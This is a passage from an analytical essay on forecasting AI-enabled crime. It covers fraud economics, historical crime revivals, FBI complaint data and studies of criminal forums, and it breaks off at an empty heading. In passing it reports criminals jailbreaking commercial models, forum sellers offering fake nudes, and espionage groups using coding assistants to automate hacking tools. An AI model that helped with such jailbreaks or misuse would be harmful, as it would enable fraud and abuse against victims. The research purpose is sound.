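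**change in t / change in f = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)**

The rarer viable victims are, the choosier a swindler has to be. In Herley's example, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is viable, the best strategy is to pursue 82% of viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one in a hundred is viable, these fall to 34% and 1.3%. So when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number of actual victims falls by a factor of about 24.

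If instead one person in a hundred is still viable but C falls to an eleventh of its value, the best strategy goes back to 82% and 18%. The swindler then finds 2.4 times as many victims but pursues 14 times as many people who will never pay. Fraudulent conversation would grow much more than fraud, and the nuisance to everyone else could be considerable, as it was with spam. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide.

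Even if replies were free, swindlers would still have reason to be selective. Herley counts people as viable targets only if the swindler can get their money, so someone whose bank blocks the transfer isn't viable, however gullible they are. AI doesn't obviously change that. But free replies would weaken a defence Herley recommends, which is to waste swindlers' time with fake victims. Fake victims do far less harm to a swindle run by a program than to one run by ten people, unless they also use up mule accounts or senior staff's time.

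Herley's algebra is sound, but there is little evidence that it explains real emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted the emails people sent but had no data on which ones worked. Perhaps newcomers with little money copy a cheap old format and mostly fail, while a few better emails make most of the profit. The Nigerian story also predates email, so swindlers may use it partly out of habit. Herley's explanation could still be partly right even if no swindler ever reasoned this way, because those who used wasteful stories would have tended to give up.

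The two explanations are hard to separate by watching what happens next. AI helps newcomers write well and answer replies with little effort, so both explanations predict more believable emails. A better test is to look at swindlers who use AI to write their opening emails but still answer replies by hand. Herley's argument implies that they should keep the silly story.

### Six stages of growth

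The profit model can show why a fraud is worth committing, but not how quickly it spreads or when it stops. For that, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat online criminals as entrepreneurs. Their account has six stages: preconditions that make the crime possible, barriers to entry, paths to scale, bottlenecks, weak defence, and saturation, the point at which something sets a limit on growth. Robocalls are a good case to try it on:

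1. **Preconditions.** Internet calls were cheap, and most people still answered calls from strangers.
2. **Barriers to entry.** In 2003 mass calling needed complicated equipment and was expensive, especially across borders. By 2018 Adrian Abramovich, whom regulators accused of running a huge robocall operation, could tell senators that free software let "anyone" do it from a home office, according to SecureLogix (2018), a telephone-security company.
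3. **Paths to scale.** Abramovich allegedly made almost 100 million calls in three months, or about a million a day.
4. **Bottlenecks.** Somebody had to talk to the people who responded. If one call in a thousand found a willing listener, and each conversation took half an hour, that many calls would have kept about 100 people busy full time. These are invented rates, but a home office clearly couldn't do it alone.
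5. **Weak defence.** Callers were hard to trace, and the government seldom pursued the fines. Abramovich faced one of $122 million.
6. **Saturation.** Call volumes have been roughly level since 2021. People may have stopped answering unknown numbers, which would lower r and make each payer more expensive to find.

People who had dealt with the equipment and the enforcement provide good evidence for the second and fifth stages. The fourth is mostly inference. The sixth fits the flat call volumes, but blocking software would explain them equally well, and nobody seems to have measured how r changed.

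Anderson and colleagues built their account from case studies and thought it might help predict new crimes. But almost any history can be made to fit six broad headings afterwards, so a forecaster has to say in advance which bottleneck will stop a crime's growth and at roughly what size. For AI fraud, a forecaster might predict that the difficulty of moving money will be the limit, in which case the price of mule accounts should rise before losses level off.

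The account also considers how criminals pay for growth. Cybercriminals can't raise money from investors, so a post on the authors' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, compares them to tech startups with the finances of an ice-cream stall. A run of bad luck can therefore bankrupt them. Herley imagines a swindler with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. The money covers 500 attempts, so there is a 60% chance that it runs out before the first victim.

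At $1.50 an attempt, the same $10,000 buys more than 6,600 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim falls to about one in 800. AI could therefore bring in many small swindlers who would previously have gone broke, even if it added little to the profits of established gangs. But they would all compete for the same victims and mules, so a rush of newcomers could also bring saturation sooner.

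## Choosing comparison cases fairly

All seven fraud episodes gathered so far are on the list because somebody thought an old fraud had come back. As with the crime harvest, few people write about technologies that criminals ignored, so a forecaster who counts only recorded cases will find that old crimes nearly always return, whatever the true rate is.

Suppose that 20 technologies spread over a century and an old crime grew after eight of them, or 40%. Writers later describe six of the eight revivals. They mention only one of the 12 technologies after which the crime did not grow, perhaps because somebody had wrongly predicted a crime wave. The record then has seven cases, six of them revivals, so the base rate looks like 86%. These numbers are invented, but the resulting record is much like the real one, which also has seven cases, with fraud growing in nearly all of them.

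If the forecaster knew how lopsided the record was, the correction would be simple:

**true odds = apparent odds ÷ (share of revivals recorded / share of non-events recorded)**

In the example, writers recorded 75% of revivals and about 8% of non-events, so a revival was nine times as likely to be recorded. The apparent odds of revival are 6 to 1. Dividing by nine gives 0.67 to 1, which is the true rate of 40%. But nobody knows the ratio for real cases. If it were three, the same record would imply a rate of 67%, and if it were 20, a rate of 23%. The only real fix is to look for the missing cases.

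### Starting from the technology

To choose comparison cases fairly, a forecaster should list technologies before looking at any crimes, using a rule that doesn't mention crime, such as "every means of communication or payment that half of American adults have used". This rule includes television and text messages as well as the telephone. In *Is There Such a Thing as "Virtual Crime"?* (2001), the American law professor Susan Brenner notes that radio and television, like the telephone, made it possible to commit fraud in new ways. That is a reason to look for figures on radio and television fraud, but it doesn't show that such fraud became common.

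The forecaster needs a list of old crimes to check, such as advance-fee fraud, confidence games, extortion, burglary, theft and robbery, and a fixed number of years to watch for changes after each technology appears. The forecaster may find that an old crime grew, that nothing changed, or that a new kind of crime appeared. More than one of these can be true of the same technology, since it may revive one crime and leave another unchanged. Cases where nobody counted the crimes need a separate label so that they aren't mistaken for cases where nothing changed.

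The base rate also depends on what is being predicted. Ten technologies and six crimes make 60 pairs. If each technology revived exactly one crime, the rate would be 100% per technology but only 17% per pair. A prediction that AI will revive some old crime is almost certain to be right, because the 100% rate applies to it. The 17% rate is the relevant one for predicting that AI will revive a particular crime, such as extortion.

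Thefts and robberies belong in the set because a technology affects them differently than it affects fraud. A telephone helps swindlers reach their victims, but it may also be what a thief wants to steal.

### Robbery at cash machines

The best-documented case outside fraud is the robbery of cash machine customers, described in Guerette and Clarke's *Product Life Cycles and Crime* (2003). The first American cash machine opened in Valdosta, Georgia, in 1971. By 1974 there were about 3,000, mostly in richer neighbourhoods, and few people used them. By 1982 there were 35,000, and robberies of customers had begun to rise. By the mid-1980s robbery was a significant problem. Banks took few uniform security measures. When New York's city council had 231 sites inspected, 26% of the indoor machines had faulty door locks and only a third had a camera. California passed a security law in 1991 that gave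 existing machines until July 1993 to comply, and New York City passed its own in 1992.

The crime took roughly 14 years to become a problem, and the remedy took about seven more. That order fits the crime harvest. The length of the watching period matters because a forecaster who stopped watching in 1976 would have recorded that nothing happened. Forecasters likewise can't yet rule out an AI crime that has not appeared by 2026.

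Los Angeles police counted 152 robberies and attempted robberies at cash machines in 1992 and 154 in 1993. The number fell to 72 in 1994 and 18 in 2000. Since the figures begin in 1992, the peak may have come earlier.

Robberies at cash machines in Los Angeles fell by 88% between 1992 and 2000, but robbery of every kind was falling there, so the drop alone doesn't show that the law worked. All robberies fell by 68% according to the paper's percentages, or 64% according to its counts, which seem to be a year out of step with each other. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant only when Guerette and Clarke adjusted for the growing number of machines, and then only at the lenient 10% level. They had to use national numbers of machines because nobody had figures for the city. When they adjusted for the number of transactions instead, the difference was not significant.

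The timing of the fall is better evidence. Robberies at cash machines fell by 53% in the first full year after the deadline, while all robberies fell by 3% or 20%, depending on which of the paper's two columns is right. In New York, robberies at machines started falling before the law took effect. Guerette and Clarke suggest that robbers had heard about the coming security measures, but the general fall in crime would also explain it.

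Robberies at cash machines should be compared with all robberies, and they made up about 0.4% of the Los Angeles total in 1993. Looking only at robberies at machines, a forecaster could easily see a huge revival, because there were no machines to rob people at before 1971 and the count had to rise from zero. Any crime named after a technology will seem to surge when the technology arrives. Robbery did reach people in a new setting, so the case counts as a revival, but it was much too small to affect the overall amount of robbery.

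### Phone theft

Phone theft was a larger revival. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) reports that it rose over two decades in which many other crimes declined. Britain has the best evidence, because a government study found rapid increases and the national victim survey added questions on phone theft in 2001/02. Farrell also cites research explaining that theft and robbery fell less than other crimes there because a rise in thefts of new, valuable portable goods, especially phones, partly offset the general decline.

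American figures rose faster but are harder to interpret. The magazine Consumer Reports estimated that 1.6 million Americans had a smartphone stolen in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. More people owned smartphones in 2013, so the risk to each owner must have risen by less than the number of victims did.

The main remedy was blacklisting. Every handset has a unique serial number, and networks can refuse service to one that its owner has reported stolen. An international database for sharing these numbers has existed since 1996, but it leaked in several places:

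- By 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to it and shared their lists daily.
- Owners without insurance had little reason to report a theft.
- Criminals could change a handset's number. Britain banned this in 2002, yet a 2008 study estimated that 5% to 8% of phones in use there had altered numbers.

British networks agreed in 2006 to block at least 80% of stolen handsets within 48 hours. The industry judged its own performance a success, but Farrell would have preferred an independent check. He expected "kill switches", which let owners disable a stolen phone remotely, to have similar weaknesses if thieves could reverse them.

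A crime can also end without any remedy. Criminals could copy the identities of early analogue mobile phones much more easily than those of the digital models that replaced them. Guerette and Clarke suggest that this kind of replacement may end some crime harvests naturally. A forecaster should record these cases separately, because they are not evidence that anyone can stop the next crime.

The table sorts five technologies by what followed them. It includes burglary and street theft, which fell as the internet spread.

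| Technology | An old crime grew | No growth found | Something new appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fax machine | | Advance-fee fraud: used for follow-up, no sign of more victims | |
| Cash machine | Robbery, in a new setting | Robbery as a whole | |
| Mobile phone | Theft and robbery of handsets | | |
| Internet telephony | Telephone fraud | | |
| Internet | Fraud against individuals | Burglary, street theft | Flooding websites, secret currency mining |

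Four of the five technologies revived at least one old crime, but the sample isn't fair because it includes only technologies whose effect on crime someone had already written about. The middle column is more useful because it shows that even a technology as important as the internet did not revive some old crimes, which a list of revivals would omit.

### Crimes with no clear ancestor

In February 2000 a Canadian nicknamed "Mafiaboy" effectively shut down the websites of CNN, Yahoo!, Amazon and eBay, among others, by flooding them with traffic. *At Light Speed* (Brenner, 2007) calls this a completely new crime. The attack involved no theft, fraud or extortion, and Brenner argues that no offence available to a prosecutor before the twentieth century covers it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 did not cover such attacks either, and Parliament had to outlaw them in 2006.

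A gap in the law is weak evidence that a crime is new. The wire was an old swindle, and New York's larceny law failed to cover its victims too. Stronger evidence is that it is hard to name an earlier crime in which one person at home could, at almost no cost, close several of the country's biggest businesses to their customers.

Some attackers commit an old crime, extortion, by flooding a website with traffic, stopping, and telling the owner to pay for "protection" against another attack. Brenner compares this to the Mafia, which used arson for the same purpose. Flooding a website can therefore be a new crime or an old one, even when the traffic is identical, so a forecaster has to classify each case by what the offender does to the victim rather than by the tool.

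Secret cryptocurrency mining is probably new too. Some cryptocurrencies pay new coins to people whose computers do the calculations that keep the system running. Criminals secretly use other people's computers for this and keep the coins. The victims lose electricity and computer speed and may never notice, but none of the money comes from them. The nearest old crime may be tapping a neighbour's electricity supply, but that saves the thief money without producing an income.

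Scholars disagree about how new ransomware is. Lusthaus (2024), in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, argues that many schemes built on malicious software are really bank fraud or extortion, because criminals can't profit without tricking somebody into infecting a computer and finding partners to collect and launder the money. Lusthaus concludes that crimes committed for profit may rarely be purely cyber-dependent. Van der Wagen and Pieters (2018), in *The hybrid victim*, find ransomware more novel. They argue that it attacks a combination of people and machines, which doesn't fit the usual idea of a victim as a single human being.

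Lusthaus's conclusion is persuasive, but his review covers only crime for profit. There are few ways to get money out of people, so most profitable crimes will resemble an old one. Mafiaboy demanded no money from the sites he shut down. Leaving out attacks like his repeats the selection error, because the review is then bound to find less that is new.

### Is cybercrime a new kind of crime?

Criminologists have argued since the late 1990s about whether the internet produces new kinds of crime. One camp, which includes Wanda Capeller, held that it does, because the internet is a new social environment with its own roles, rules and limits. It argued that criminologists need new concepts to describe these crimes. Majid Yar set out this position in a 2005 article, reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace*, and gave it "qualified support" because he had doubts about applying routine activity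 theory online.

David Wall's *What are Cybercrimes?* (2004/05) proposes an "elimination test", which classifies individual cases by what would remain if the internet disappeared. Crimes are traditional if the offenders would simply communicate another way. They are hybrid if the offenders would carry on, but with fewer victims in fewer countries. "True" cybercrimes would vanish, and Wall included spam and phishing among them.

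Whether a crime could exist without the internet depends on what we call it. Spam could not exist without it, because the word means unwanted electronic messages, but swindlers mailed unwanted letters by the million before they moved to email.

Others argue that the differences of degree add up. *The internet and its opportunities for cybercrime* (Koops, 2010) lists 12 features of the internet that help criminals, including global reach, automation and anonymity. One is that tiny thefts can be worth committing. A thief who takes half a cent from each of 10,000 bank accounts, a thousand times over, makes $50,000, and no single victim has much reason to complain. *Criminal law and Cyberspace as a Challenge for Legal Research* (Koops, 2012) argues that the scale and variety of cybercrime support calling it a distinctive form of crime, even where the crimes are traditional.

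Grabosky can reasonably reply that reach, speed and automation affect how easily an offender can act but give nobody a new motive. In his examples, an employee disables an employer's computers out of revenge, and people paralyse the CIA's website for ideological reasons. He also thought that routine activity theory could explain both single incidents and long-term trends. If he was right, even the Mafiaboy case can be explained without a new theory of crime.

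This is a strong answer to Capeller, but explaining an attack afterwards by revenge or love of adventure is much easier than foreseeing it. People had those motives in 1900, and nothing about them would have suggested flooding a website. A forecaster needs to ask whether someone who knew the old crimes well could have roughly described the new one in advance. Such a person could have done so for advance-fee fraud by email, but probably not for flooding.

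### A test fixed in advance

A loose enough description makes any crime look old, as the electricity charge against early hackers showed. "Deception for gain", for example, covers the Spanish Prisoner, a rigged card game and a cloned voice on the telephone. In CircleID's *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005), Brenner defended a broad description, calling cybercrime a "method crime", one that differs only in the offender's tool. The law does not distinguish homicide by poison from homicide by stabbing, and she saw no reason to treat computers differently. This makes sense for courts, which need to punish the same harm in the same way. But *What is cybercrime?* takes the approach as far as treating website flooding as vandalism or a common nuisance, and malicious software as theft of processing power.

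The opposite mistake is to describe a crime by its tool, so that every robocall fraud counts as new because robocalls didn't exist before. A forecaster who can choose the description after seeing the crime can classify it as either old or new.

Brenner's 2001 article contains part of the solution. She compares offences by four fixed elements: the conduct, the offender's state of mind, the circumstances and the harm. Fixing the elements beforehand is right, but hers are too broad for forecasting. Fraud, for instance, is a knowingly false statement that gets the victim to hand over property, and that describes every swindle covered so far. A narrower test asks three questions:

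1. **Is it the same lie?** The forecaster writes down what the victim believes in one sentence, such as "a stranger has a fortune he can't reach and will share it if I help". For extortion and robbery the threat takes the place of the lie, and for theft the way of taking the property.
2. **Is the relationship with the victim the same?** The offender might pose as an official, spend weeks becoming a friend, or remain a stranger.
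3. **Does the offender get paid in the same way?** This means who pays and what they think they are paying for, or how the offender turns stolen property into money. Cash, cheque and cryptocurrency all count as the same, because otherwise any new payment system would make every crime new.

A crime counts as old if its lie or threat and its payment both match those of an earlier crime, and the earlier crime is documented from before the technology spread. If a crime has no lie or threat, or no payment, the missing element does not count as a match. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a crime is old.

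| Crime | Closest earlier crime | Lie or threat | Relationship | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian email | Prisoner letter | Same | Same | Same | Old |
| "Pig butchering" | The wire | Same, though the profit now seems legal | Same | Same | Old |
| Robbery at a cash machine | Street robbery | Same | Same | Same | Old |
| Phone theft | Theft of other valuables | Same | Same | Same | Old |
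| Flooding a website for "protection" money | Protection racket with arson | Same | Same | Same | Old |
| Ransomware | Ransom for stolen property | Same | Disputed | Same | Disputed |
| Flooding a website with no demand | Vandalism | None | Same | None | New |
| Secret currency mining | Theft of electricity | Similar | Same | Different | New |

The test works best on frauds, because it was designed around persuading a victim to pay. It works worst on crimes committed for fun or politics, where two of the three answers may be blank. Classifying all of those crimes as new would wrongly include ordinary vandalism, such as breaking a window, but the test is only needed for crimes that involve new technology.

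A forecaster can still cheat by choosing what "same lie" means. It could mean the exact wording, in which case almost no crime is old, or any false promise of money. The forecaster therefore has to write the sentence describing the old crime before reading about the new one. Two people should then classify the crimes separately, whether the technology is the telephone or AI, and publish how often they disagreed. Disputed cases should be counted once as old and once as new. In the table, that gives five old crimes out of eight, or six if ransomware is old. A forecast passes only if it is right under both counts.

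## What criminals have done with AI so far

To use that test on AI, a forecaster needs a record of what criminals have done with it, and that record is patchy. The best official count covers only 2025, and studies of criminals' own conversations stop in the middle of 2026. The evidence for autumn 2026, when hacking with AI seems to have risen sharply, is mostly warnings. A forecast made at the end of 2026 has to fit all of this, including the parts that nobody measured well.

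### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first tracked AI as a category in 2025, when it received 22,364 AI-related complaints with reported losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

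These figures are an imprecise count of crimes committed with AI. A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to" AI, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. The complaint could come from someone who saw a fake video of a celebrity, suspected that a chat partner was a program, or invested in a bogus "AI trading system" run by a swindler who used no AI. The label also leaves out victims who never suspected that AI had been used to deceive them.

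The table gives the AI-related complaints for ten types of crime, with their share of all the losses that victims of that crime reported.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
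| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Advance-fee fraud | 105 | $1.6m | 1.1% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

The FBI's full list of types adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, so about 40% of the AI-related complaints, with 11% of the losses, have no listed type. Roughly a quarter of all IC3 complaints also lack one, so the gap isn't unique to AI, but it makes the smaller rows in the table less reliable.

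Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The "AI-related" label is most likely to mislead in this category, because swindlers can pitch AI as an investment without using it to commit the fraud. The FBI describes swindlers who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once, or to make videos in which famous people endorse a scheme. It gives no figures for how often either happens, or for how often AI was only the supposed investment.

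The FBI points out that investment losses of every kind exceeded $8 billion, while $632 million had a reported link to AI, and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most investment swindlers had not used AI. If half of the $632 million came from schemes that only advertised AI, criminals' own use of it would explain at most about $580 million of the $893 million in total AI-linked losses. If swindlers instead used AI in a quarter of all investment fraud, losses from that fraud alone would be about $2.2 billion. Both shares are hypothetical, and the complaint data can't rule out either.

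beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. The group builds on the FBI's IC3 figures, and its totals for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about 7.1 times the losses victims reported. It seems to have applied the same multiplier to both, in which case the $6.3 billion adds no separate evidence about AI.

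Only 130 of the AI-related complaints involved data breaches, malicious software, networks of hijacked computers or ransomware, with losses of $6.3 million. This is weak evidence that hackers made little use of AI in 2025, because a hacked company usually can't tell whether the intruder used it. The reported ransomware loss of zero is even weaker evidence, because the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and repair costs, and many victims report no loss.

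The same problem may explain why the 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise cost an average of $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for all cases. AI may have helped criminals steal more, but companies also investigate big losses more thoroughly, so they are more likely to discover that a voice on the phone was fake.

People over 60 made 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses from them. They made 20% of all complaints and suffered 37% of all losses. So older people lose more per complaint than others with or without AI, and their complaints are less likely to mention AI. It is unclear from the complaints whether swindlers use AI less often on older people or older people notice it less often.

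2025 is the first year with IC3's AI label, so there is no trend yet. The 2026 figure will probably be higher even if criminals change nothing, because more people will have heard of AI and will think to mention it. Forecasting the IC3 figure therefore requires predicting victims' awareness of AI as well as crime.

### Cloned voices and sexual images

Criminals have for years phoned people, especially grandparents, posing as a relative who needs money in an emergency. Voice cloning makes the impersonation more convincing. The FBI reports that victims lost more than $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025. It gives the figure in its chapter on AI but doesn't separate cloned voices from callers who simply sounded upset, and it doesn't give the number of complaints. Even if every case involved a cloned voice, these scams would account for only about 0.6% of AI-related losses.

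That is a small sum for a crime that gets so much attention. Some victims will have paid without ever learning that the voice was a copy. But victims usually find out within hours that the real relative is safe, so this use of AI should be easier to notice than most. The criminals may also have little need for voice cloning, since they ran this swindle before without it, and panic probably persuades victims more than the quality of the voice does. In December 2025 the FBI warned of a related trick in which criminals altered "proof of life" pictures to collect ransoms for kidnappings that never happened.

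The figures for sexual extortion are much larger. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025 and passed more than 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. In most cases, a stranger pretends to want a relationship, obtains an intimate picture, and threatens to publish it. Losses averaged about $690 among the roughly 64,000 people who gave their age, and $115 among those under 20, though the money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

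AI could let offenders commit this crime without first winning the victim's trust, because they could fabricate a sexual picture from an ordinary photograph. In the profit model, each threat would then cost much less to make. Under the test for old crimes, this would still be an old crime, since the threat and the payment would be the same as in ordinary blackmail and only the relationship would differ. However, it could reach people who had never sent anyone a picture.

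Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) don't show extortion with AI-made sexual pictures happening on a large scale in 2025. IC3 counted 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion of all kinds. Even if all of them involved sexual pictures, they would equal about 2.4% of the submissions on sexual extortion. A few more may be filed under other headings, such as harassment, which had 763. This count is more reliable than most in this section, because victims know whether they ever posed for the picture. It would still miss offenders who use a language model to pose as teenagers.

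Supply doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, one seller was already offering in 2023 to turn pictures of any woman into fake nudes for a dollar each. They suggest tracking such prices to see how well the safeguards on AI models work, since people only pay for what they can't easily make. In early 2026, X's image generator, Grok, let users with no skill produce sexualised pictures of real people. The FBI's 2025 figures predate that, so the 2.4% may already be out of date.

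AI-generated images also weaken the main method of detecting child sexual abuse images online. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) explains that platforms find these images mostly by comparing files with digital fingerprints of images already known to investigators. This worked because a few hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. The national clearing house already received over 20 million reports in 2024, and its staff coped with a surge from a single viral meme only because software could group the copies. A similar number of unique images would be much harder to handle.

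### What criminals tell each other

Complaints come from victims, who often can't see how a crime works. Criminals talk about things they never do, but their conversations are the best evidence of what they tried and abandoned.

Hughes and colleagues analysed part of an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They searched for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "Claude" and found 808,526 discussion threads, 97,895 of which began after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Software sorted these into 122 topics, and the team examined 11 about AI. Two researchers then read about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them read over 20,000 more.

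The researchers also had a language model pick out threads about using AI to write code. About four in five of its choices were relevant, but it almost always failed to correctly label what had changed for the poster. Its selection made AI coding look far more common than the random samples did. The random samples are therefore the better guide, and anyone who used only a model to read such forums would have overestimated the change.

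The most successful uses of AI were in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume. People generated blogs in bulk to collect advertising money, ran networks of fake social media accounts, and wrote e-books with a chatbot, earning perhaps a few hundred dollars a week. Even these schemes needed a lot of human editing to avoid detection. Much of this is more a nuisance than a crime, and none of it required a new idea, because the people involved already relied on automation and were replacing one tool with another.

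Romance fraud was the clearest case of criminals using AI in an old scam. Some swindlers used it to talk to more people at once, and others to make pictures and voices for a few promising targets. Some used it to get fake accounts past identity checks. Those who tried full automation reported that customers exposed the program by asking a complicated question. One seller of sexual content claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and to hold occasional video calls using a fake face, though other users disputed how well voice cloning worked.

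They also complained about what AI was doing to their market. Some thought that lonely people were turning to legitimate chatbots, and that everyone had become more suspicious of strangers who might be programs. A few advised going back to real human conversation and charging more for it. This matters for the idea that conversation is the bottleneck in the long confidence game. If AI lets every swindler hold conversations at little cost, victims may value them less, and a smaller share would then pay. The evidence is a handful of comments by people with an interest in discouraging competitors, so it deserves little weight in a forecast. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ten times as many conversations would bring ten times as many victims.

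Technical crime changed little. For several years sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for criminals, and the press covered them widely. Forum members mostly asked for free access, then reported that the tools produced poor code. The sellers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. An earlier study, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found 212 such services running on only eight underlying systems.

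AI helped criminals who could already program, mostly with routine code, much as it helped honest programmers. Beginners gained little because they couldn't spot its mistakes. They also had less need for it, since anyone can get ready-made criminal tools without writing code. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to find a new security flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

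The safeguards on commercial models seem to have helped. From late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to models they could run on their own computers. These models don't change once downloaded, but users found them slower and much less capable.

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's model, for programming, just as the software industry did. Most used it to write the ordinary code that an illegal business needs. Many then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built, and some described doing low-paid manual work to top up their income from fraud. The researchers concluded that there was still no evidence of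 a major disruption of hacking, and they advised policymakers "don't panic".

Experts who defend online platforms thought that AI had greatly increased the scale and speed of attacks and made harmful content easier to create. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held six-hour workshops with 43 of these experts, who work on scams, child safety, harassment, elections and extremism. Their view conflicts with the forum study less than it seems to, because they were talking largely about content, such as fake pictures and propaganda, where the forums also show real uptake. The forum study has much better evidence on whether AI turns novices into capable hackers, because it is based on what novices wrote after trying.

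Open forums give only a partial picture, however. Anyone can join them, so they contain few members of large organised gangs and nobody who works only in closed groups. The researchers found almost nothing about AI in fraud against companies, and suspect that more professional groups do it elsewhere. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet.

The researchers reply that a real breakthrough would have created a trade in tools and guides, as earlier ones did, and they saw no such trade in AI agents for running criminal businesses. This argument may be weaker for AI than for older tools. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the mainstream companies' products, which could already do it. If a general-purpose model does the job, criminals don't need to buy a special one, so they could be using AI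 widely even if nobody is selling criminal tools.

### Where in a fraud AI appears

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) examined mentions of AI at each step of a fraud. The team collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities on Dread. Dread is a large English-language forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through anonymity software. The team assigned each community to one step in a fraud, from getting the technical tools to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". They found 1,102 posts and comments that used at least one.

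| Step in the fraud | What members discuss | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Getting past bank security | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
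| Extraction | Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of the 1,102 mentions of AI, and the communities for the last two steps produced eight between them. That fits the idea that moving the money is the bottleneck and that AI has done little to ease it. But those two communities are small, with less than 5% of all posts. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the non-hacking communities did, there would have been about 24 mentions. So AI came up about a third as often as one would expect, which is a real difference but a much smaller one than it appears from the raw counts.

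The first mention of AI in the execution community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues use these delays as a rough estimate of how long a new capability takes to spread from the early steps of a fraud to the late ones. But three posts in one community and five in the other are too few to support that estimate. In a small community where hardly anyone mentions AI, the first mention will tend to come late by chance.

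The study also counts mentions of AI, not use of it, so it includes jokes about ChatGPT and misses daily use that people don't mention. Even in the hacking community, 99% of posts and comments didn't mention AI, though the study describes it as saturating the communities where people share knowledge. Mentions did rise about twentyfold after ChatGPT appeared, from 1.4 a month. In the hacking community, threads about AI drew no more replies than other threads, which probably means that members had come to regard it as ordinary.

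None of the six steps is talking to the victim. The people on Dread mostly discuss stolen cards, refunds, false documents and banks, and "execution" here means getting past a bank's defences, not persuading a lonely person to invest. For confidence games, the study is therefore good evidence on one suspected bottleneck, moving the money, but almost none on the other, talking to the victim. Voice cloning barely came up either. Of 242 matches for fake pictures, video and sound, 218 were the word "deepfake", which leaves at most 24 for voice cloning and every other term in that group.

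Posts about laundering drew a median of four comments, compared with two or three for posts about the other steps of fraud. The researchers suggest that people ask for detailed advice because laundering problems differ from case to case and mistakes are expensive. They expect that if AI becomes useful in the later steps of fraud, it will show up in laundering first. This is plausible, since language models are good at giving patient, specific advice. AI use in laundering would also be an early sign that the limit on fraud's growth was loosening, and a forecaster could watch for it by repeating the same word count.

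### What the companies see

AI companies can read how criminals use their models, so they know things that victims and forum members don't. But they generally don't publish the data behind their misuse reports, and each company sees only its own customers, so the reports miss criminals who run open models on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues add that security firms, which also publish reports, gain from presenting small experiments as a major threat.

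In its report on computer espionage, Anthropic found that spying groups had used coding assistants to run freely available hacking tools automatically and on a larger scale, but had not invented new methods. Critics replied that the groups seemed to fail very often and that the gain in efficiency was unclear. Nobody outside the company can settle this. For forecasters, the report is firm evidence that skilled groups had tried the approach, but weak evidence of how well it worked.

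One study cited by Hughes and colleagues found more reports of cryptocurrency scams and more abusive internet addresses after ChatGPT's release than before it. But scam losses had already been climbing steeply for years, so a rise after any date in that period would be unsurprising.

### The rise in hacking in autumn 2026

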